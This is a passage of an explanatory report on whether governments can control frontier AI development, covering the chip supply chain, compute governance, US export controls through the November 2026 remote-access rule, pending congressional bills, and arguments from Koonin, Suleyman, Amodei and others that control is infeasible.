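# Whether governments can control frontier AI development: export controls, foreign competition and the spread of models

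## What it takes to build a frontier model and what a government can restrict

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Two American examples from November 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and the chips these companies use depend on machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea and factories in Taiwan.

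The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose obligations on developers whose models exceed a certain size. Some people want an international agreement to slow or halt the most advanced AI work. People disagree about whether any of this can succeed, partly because the facts are uncertain and partly because they mean different things by "control".

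### What "control" can mean

Government control of frontier AI can take three forms. The first is domestic regulation. A government can require companies on its territory to report large projects, test a model before release, guard it against theft, or stop work. The second is denying others a necessary input, usually through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. The third is an agreement in which rival states accept the same limits and find some way to check on one another.

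These forms of control can fail for different reasons, so evidence against one may have no bearing on another. If smugglers get large numbers of chips into China, that undermines the effort to deny China chips, but it doesn't reduce Washington's power to order a company in California to halt a project. Likewise, a government with full control over its own companies still has no authority over a laboratory abroad.

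Whether a policy succeeds depends on its aim as well as its method. Preventing a kind of model from ever existing is very hard, because a single developer outside the rules can defeat the effort. Delay is a less demanding aim, since even a leaky embargo can leave a rival with fewer chips than it wants and later models than it would otherwise have had. Shaping development is also less demanding. Here a government accepts that someone will build the model and tries to influence who builds it, how securely, and after what tests. A policy that fails completely as a ban could still delay a model by two years, and the debate would then be about how to use that time.

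### The chain of production

Advanced chips begin with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* explains that older deep-ultraviolet machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. Of the 300 new lithography systems ASML reported selling in 2025, 131 were the leading "immersion" type of deep-ultraviolet machine. A chipmaker without EUV therefore has a serious handicap, but it can still work with deep-ultraviolet machines.

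The machines go to chip factories, where the dominant firm is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It earned 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. Those figures cover all types of chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, although it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

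An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive component of the chip, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Three firms supply it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share of the market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and that of the American firm Micron at 18%. The three firms ship the memory to TSMC, which joins it to the processor.

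Chip design is mostly an American business. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, of which Nvidia accounted for roughly half by number and over 66% by computing power. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, as does China's Huawei, whose chips were about 6% of the total in 2025. A leading design takes a year or longer, and the firms that do this work have tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS. The finished design is a set of files describing the chip's layout. These files are much easier to steal than a 165-ton chipmaking machine, but they are of little use without a factory that can make the chip.

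The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. Chips differ in processing power, or compute, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is rough because a chip's real value depends on the job.

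Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a capital cost of $35 billion and an electrical capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and by November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners and leaves out chips smuggled into China. It also does not show where the compute is located, since American companies can put data centres abroad. However, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

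Frontier AI developers often rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that wants to monitor or interrupt frontier development can therefore go to a few cloud providers as well as to the developers. But renting also makes it harder to deny chips to prohibited countries, because people there can use chips located in a permitted country over a network, which is known as remote access.

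The next step is the training run, in which the developer passes a large amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP. The largest run for which Epoch AI has a figure is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the rental price in that estimate, around $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $490 million would pay for about 240 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on 200,000 chips. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the leading models of late 2026 may well have used more than Grok 4.

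All this spending produces a file of weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Some developers give copies away. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models for anyone to download. The larger one has 1.6 trillion weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on Hugging Face, the website that hosts them. At one byte per weight, that is 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

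The last link is users' access to inference, which means running a trained model on a request. When the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, customers reach the model over the internet, and the developer can refuse or disconnect them. Nobody can do this with a model whose weights are already public.

Answering one query takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model, but answering a great many queries takes a lot. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). During 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users (inference). In 2024, the year for which Epoch AI has an estimate, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments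 rather than final training runs. A law that counts only the FLOP in the final run would miss most of that research compute.

### Why compute is the usual target

A government could in principle act at any of these links, or on the researchers and their ideas. In practice most proposals start with the chips. Tim Hwang had drawn attention to the importance of hardware in 2018, but the first full statement of the case came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, do not all endorse every claim in it. They argue that compute matters a great deal to what a frontier model can do, and that four properties make it unusually easy to govern: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Their ratings of compute against the other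 ingredients of AI, and against the trained model that results, are judgements rather than measurements:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

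Compute is detectable because a frontier project needs thousands of chips in one place, with the power lines and cooling to match. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the largest AI supercomputers drew dozens of megawatts. A gigawatt site is harder to hide, so compute has become easier to detect since then. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and because most large data centres hold ordinary servers, a satellite photograph of the building does not show what is running inside. Detection would also become harder if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

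A resource is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. But once a paper or a set of weights is public, anyone can copy it almost for free, and removing the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem" and give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Trained models get a middling score in the table because a developer can keep its weights secret for a time, but a single theft or decision to publish would end that secrecy.

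Chips are also easy to count, and their speed and memory are specified. Research talent can't be measured that way, and a government that tried to ration it would soon run into civil liberties objections. With computing power, lawmakers can write a numerical threshold into a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level at the time. Such thresholds become outdated as developers use more computing power. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's records to exceed the order's threshold, and Epoch AI projected from the trend that about 30 models would do so by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and better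 algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government has only a few firms to deal with, and new suppliers cannot appear quickly because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But the critical firms answer to different governments. The United States has most of the designers and cloud companies, while the Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has most of TSMC's plants, and South Korea has the two largest makers of HBM. The United States can deny chips to a rival only if these three allies cooperate or if US rules cover goods made there. Epoch AI found that the median gap between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so a country that stops receiving new chips cannot keep training frontier models on its old ones for long.

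Besides denying others compute, governments can track who has it. A domestic regulator that knows who has large clusters knows which companies to inspect, and rival states that signed an agreement could use the same information to look for cheating. Sastry and colleagues discuss all of these uses and add that a government might also use compute to change the overall pace of AI progress.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in controlling AI through compute. Training is visible because it requires so many chips, but running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen, so that visibility is largely lost once the weights are in circulation. They conclude that governments must regulate development as well as use, because once a dangerous model is in many hands, it is too late to find every copy. Small specialised models can also be dangerous while needing little compute. Restrictions also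 give people a reason to divert chips or to build a supply chain beyond the controlling government's reach.

The most ambitious attempt to act on several links at once was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, before companies had to comply. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out its terms. The rule gave most countries a basic allowance of compute equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027 and limited how much of their compute American companies could place abroad. It required approved data-centre operators to tell the authorities when someone trained an advanced model, and it put the weights of such models under export control unless the developer had made them public. CSIS warned that this exemption would push countries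 under the caps towards open models, to which China was already the most prolific contributor.

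## How US export controls on AI chips work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. Its rules apply when goods cross a border or change hands abroad. They work less well when people use chips remotely, and much of the recent rule-making is meant to address this.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Many of the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia go into servers elsewhere in Asia and never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under US law. The rule covers a product made abroad if certain American technology or software was used directly to make either the product or essential equipment in the factory that produced it. Advanced chip factories all depend on American machines and design software, so in practice the rule covers every advanced AI chip TSMC or Samsung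 makes. The US government can't police a factory in Taiwan, but a company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers.

US export controls also apply to a chip after its first sale. A buyer in Malaysia may need a licence to send the chip on to China (a "reexport") or to pass it to another company in Malaysia (an "in-country transfer").

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS decides on applications after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the regulations set a review policy for each type of case. Under a "presumption of denial", the application will normally fail. Under "case-by-case review", there is no such presumption, and BIS can approve a sale with conditions. By changing the review policy, the government can loosen or tighten a control considerably without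 changing the list of goods that need a licence.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. For many of them, the requirement also covers ordinary goods that anyone else in their country could buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC since 2020. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations in one day, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

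A listed firm can try to get around the list by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it then suspended the change as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was set to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

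The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment, and goods for use in Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but no less processing power, and sold them to China legally.

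BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips do short operations faster than long ones. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about half as many 16-bit operations, and its TPP is about 15,832 either way. The 2023 limit was 4,800, with a lower limit for small chips with high processing power for their size. BIS also began to require licences for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in another country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put the chip rules into effect on 17 November.

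Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP of about 2,368 was well under the limit, but it had fast memory, which helps in running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence even for this chip. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

The text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the government dropped the rule. Because some of the text restated older guidance, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

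The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The MI325X, at about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips far exceed it.

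The seller has to certify that American customers have enough supply and that the exports won't delay their orders. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists further terms, including independent testing, checks on the customer, a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China, set at half the volume of the same product that the seller ships to American customers. The tariff applies because the chips enter the United States for testing before going on to China.

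### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could legally rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So although a data centre's owner needed permission to receive certain chips in certain places, nobody needed permission to let a Chinese customer use them.

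The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The text uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, in line with an executive order. BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. Huang has since returned to the job. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule instead of BIS, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

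Under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Renting itself is still not treated as an export. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan among them. BIS reviews applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

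"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which takes about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. In a current Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, each Blackwell chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives each chip a TPP of 40,000 (5,000 × 8) and the 72-chip rack a total of 2,880,000. The chips in the newer GB300 NVL72 are strongest at 4-bit arithmetic, performing about 15,000 trillion operations a second. Each has a TPP of 60,000 (15,000 × 4), because the regulations use whichever bit length gives the highest figure.

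| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Number needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 2,880,000 | 4.2 racks, or 300 chips |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 4,320,000 | 2.8 racks, or 200 chips |

This threshold is tiny by the standards of frontier training, since 758 H100s would need about 36 years to complete Grok 4's training run. The Biden administration had treated more than twice that quantity as too small to worry about. An exception in its Diffusion Rule let a single buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). So although BIS presents the new rule mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, it also affects much smaller projects and the everyday serving of models to users.

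The rule counts "linked data centers" together, to prevent a data-centre operator from staying under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Small rentals from unconnected operators seem to fall outside the limit. They would be little use for a large training run, in which the chips must exchange data constantly, but they could still be used to answer users' queries.

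Two other features make the control harder to avoid. First, it applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and begins renting them to a Chinese company a year later, the operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Second, the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so a controlled American chip is still controlled inside a foreign-made server.

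Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", which could stop them buying more American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of these older arrangements could be challenged.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat. This matters to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese firm that created TikTok, which use AI chips for recommendations as well as for chatbots. The same chips can do either job, so enforcing the exemption properly would require knowing what the customer is running on them.

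The rule also lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where chips are at high risk of being diverted to prohibited buyers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five, whoever will use them. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), they do not need this licence if the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption does not cover the data-centre control. Microsoft could send chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence for that destination, but would need one if it planned to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to a Chinese company. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export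 control system.

A Chinese designer might order AI chips from TSMC through a company in another country and describe them as something harmless. To prevent this, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required chip factories and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS had approved the designer, or an approved packaging firm confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November rule removes some of these options for designers that are based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, or whose parent company is in one.

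Finally, BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its unenforced control on model weights, so the US control list no longer has an entry for them. BIS kept one of the Diffusion Rule's extensions, which applies the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to destinations worldwide.

Companies reacted before any deadline had passed. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article adds that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These reports date from the first two weeks, when companies did not yet know how freely BIS would grant licences.

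### What Chinese companies can still do legally

Chinese companies can still use advanced American chips that are located in the United States. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, the sale is not an export, so the November rule does not apply. A Chinese company can rent the chips from an American cloud provider and use them from Beijing. It can also build its own American data centre through a subsidiary and use that from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

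The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips came through data centres in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group attributes most of this access to ByteDance, with the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of the year. At 40,000 TPP each, that is some 200 times the threshold that would trigger a licence requirement abroad. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. Some of the capacity may be unrelated to ByteDance's AI models, because the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

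Washington restricts rentals in Malaysia but permits them in Virginia, where the US government can collect intelligence more easily and could cut off a customer much more easily. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that the ease of collecting intelligence in the US is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. The arrangement was deliberate, according to Huang, who told a Senate committee on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy".

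A Chinese company can also buy H200s if BIS approves the sale, and it can rent computing power above the threshold abroad if the data centre obtains a licence. Smaller rentals and recommender systems require no licence. The company can also use its existing chips and whatever chips Chinese factories can make.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the machines and components that Chinese factories need, to limit what those factories can make. American firms make many of these machines, but ASML is Dutch and several other important suppliers are Japanese. If only the American firms had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought more from the Dutch and Japanese ones.

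The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to send an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced immersion machines, and a year later it took over licensing of some less advanced immersion models that the United States had already restricted. Japan introduced licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Both governments acted under American pressure, but they used their own laws and decide on licences themselves. Chinese factories can still buy many older machines.

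In December 2024, the United States extended its export controls to more goods made abroad. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes this change, along with new entries on the control list for high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. BIS added two foreign direct product rules, one for machines going to China and certain other countries, and the other for goods going to particular Chinese chip factories on the Entity List. It exempted machines from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose own controls it judged adequate, but not machines from South Korea.

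The memory controls most affect South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which need an American licence to sell advanced HBM to a Chinese chip designer, even if they make the memory in South Korea. These controls cover memory sold separately. HBM that is already part of a finished AI chip, such as the H20, falls under the rules for that chip.

The US government has further leverage over the same two companies because both run large memory factories in China that depend on American equipment. Their standing authorisation to bring in machines expired at the end of 2025, and Introl reports that they now depend on annual licences. The government can therefore reconsider every year whether these factories may be re-equipped.

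### Bills before Congress

BIS can reverse most of these policies as quickly as it made them. Some members of Congress want to write restrictions into law, and four bills are relevant.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). During the ban, no administration could ease controls on Blackwell chips as BIS did in January for the H200, which is one generation older.

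The Chip Security Act is a bill against chip smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require that exported chips have a way to check whether they have been illegally diverted. The Secretary could choose a location check, in which the chip responds to signals over a network, or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman objects that a data centre's owner could prepare for a periodic audit, and argues that inspections should come without warning.

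The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to align their controls with American ones, and would extend US restrictions to their companies' products if they did not.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips without attaching conditions to their shipment. This could also let it restrict Chinese customers' use of data centres in the United States. The House passed the bill 369–22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

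In July 2026 lawmakers moved the first three of these bills into the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than one on its own. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last of the key lawmakers to agree to include three chip-export bills.

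On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that would further restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill before it went to the president.

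## The case that governments cannot control AI development

Few people who write about AI policy think governments have no influence over it at all. The usual claim is that someone will go on building more capable models whatever governments do. The argument has five premises:

1. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI spreads, and no government can recall it.
2. A state that slows its own developers falls behind one that doesn't.
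3. A worldwide limit fails if even one capable state or company ignores it.
4. Officials learn of advances too late to act on them.
5. States want the technology too much to restrain it for long.

Koonin (2026) makes the fullest recent version of this case in *Regulating AI Development*. Steven Koonin is a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but argues that they cannot control the development of new frontier models.

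### The premises and who holds them

Koonin points out that the main methods behind today's language models are in the open literature, including the basic network design, the use of human feedback in training, and the scaling laws that relate a model's ability to the size of its training run. He concludes that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". That is not true of today's frontier models, which take far more computing power than his example, a model with 70 billion weights trained on a rented cluster. Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model of that size, took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one-eightieth as much as Grok 4.

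The premise becomes stronger over time because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the trend continued at the slow end of that range, after about eleven years a single H100 could do the work of the 200,000 that Grok 4's seven-week training run would have needed. At the fast end, that would happen in three years. The range is wide and nobody knows whether either rate will last, so it is uncertain how long any control on compute would remain effective.

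President Trump is the most prominent person to argue that slowing down means losing. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). His adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, had warned in June that the United States led China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

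Trump and Sacks mostly argue that the government should not restrain AI companies, rather than that it cannot. Trump said in the same remarks that "we can put up guardrails". Sacks argues in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that safety is the developers' job and that public alarm "is becoming a panic". On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord under which they police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord's text leaves room for later laws.

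Koonin argues from the history of treaties that nations comply only when compliance demands little of them, citing the climate agreements and repeated violations of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He expects more defection from an AI treaty, because defecting would bring military as well as economic advantages. He also thinks a treaty would bind the wrong countries, because outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying but could not check an authoritarian state with secret research programmes.

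Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they reply that if the leaders of several major powers believed their survival depended on a ban, and said they would act in self-defence, even a leader who disagreed would probably not defy them. Barnett similarly thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few holdouts, provided they did not have too many chips. Both replies assume that the major powers already agree, but they currently don't.

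Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments act too late. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. Congress can take several years to pass one law. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until those effects have become hard to manage. Barnett writes that without reporting rules, a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

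In the same essay, Amodei still proposes mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block unsafe models. A slow legislature can regulate a fast-changing technology by giving an agency powers in advance, as Congress has done with aircraft and medicines.

The remaining premise is that governments have stronger motives to allow AI development than to restrain it. Koonin argues that few people outside government wanted nuclear weapons, whereas a sustained halt to AI would require doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers to give something up. He thinks no administration could hold out against them for long. Oblinger, in *Cant Stop*, compares companies and nations to a person holding their breath. They control each choice, but the need for profit and power soon overrides any decision to stop. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the United States has no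 reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. It considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both "at present", and suggests that durable rules may come only after a crisis.

Another version of this argument is that governments lack the means to control AI even when they want to. According to GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late*, private companies control every aspect of AI and in effect make the rules in their own domains. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes an episode in June 2026 that counts against this, in which the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

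### Suleyman's containment and Amodei's "infeasible"

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", and people often cite it as an argument that nobody can control AI. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, defines containment as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms constraining and controlling ...". He argues that useful technologies from stone tools to the printing press have always spread and improved, and that geopolitical rivalry, large profits and an open research culture also drive AI.

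In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman writes that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible", and then that for everyone's sake it must be. His book ends with ten steps towards it. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, they begin with far more funding for safety engineering and with audits of safety measures. In an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, given after he joined Microsoft, he still called containment "almost impossible in many respects" but said the attempt had to continue. In September 2026 he told the BBC that AI needs tighter guardrails, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*. Suleyman never quite shows that containment can work. His claim that it "must be possible" reflects how bad he thinks failure would be, which isn't evidence that success is likely.

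In November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), but his reasons mostly concern desirability. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and it depends on what rivals would do.

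In the same essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It would also govern the overall pace of frontier development and set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI without human help. He wants the United States to keep its export controls and seek coordination with China on safety. He thus supports considerable control even though he rejects a stop. His company's business depends on development continuing, which is a reason to examine closely his claim that a stop is "infeasible".

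Barnett's argument complicates Amodei's distinction. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and he argues that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same machinery as halting it. Either way, a government has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. If he is right, anyone who thinks governments could enforce a slower pace of frontier training can't also hold that the machinery for a halt is out of reach. The obstacle to a halt would then be political, because states may accept a slower pace but refuse to stop.

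### The encryption precedent

The most commonly cited precedent is the US attempt to control encryption software. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally export ordinary commercial software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In 1995, a researcher in France found one of these keys in eight days, largely using idle computers.

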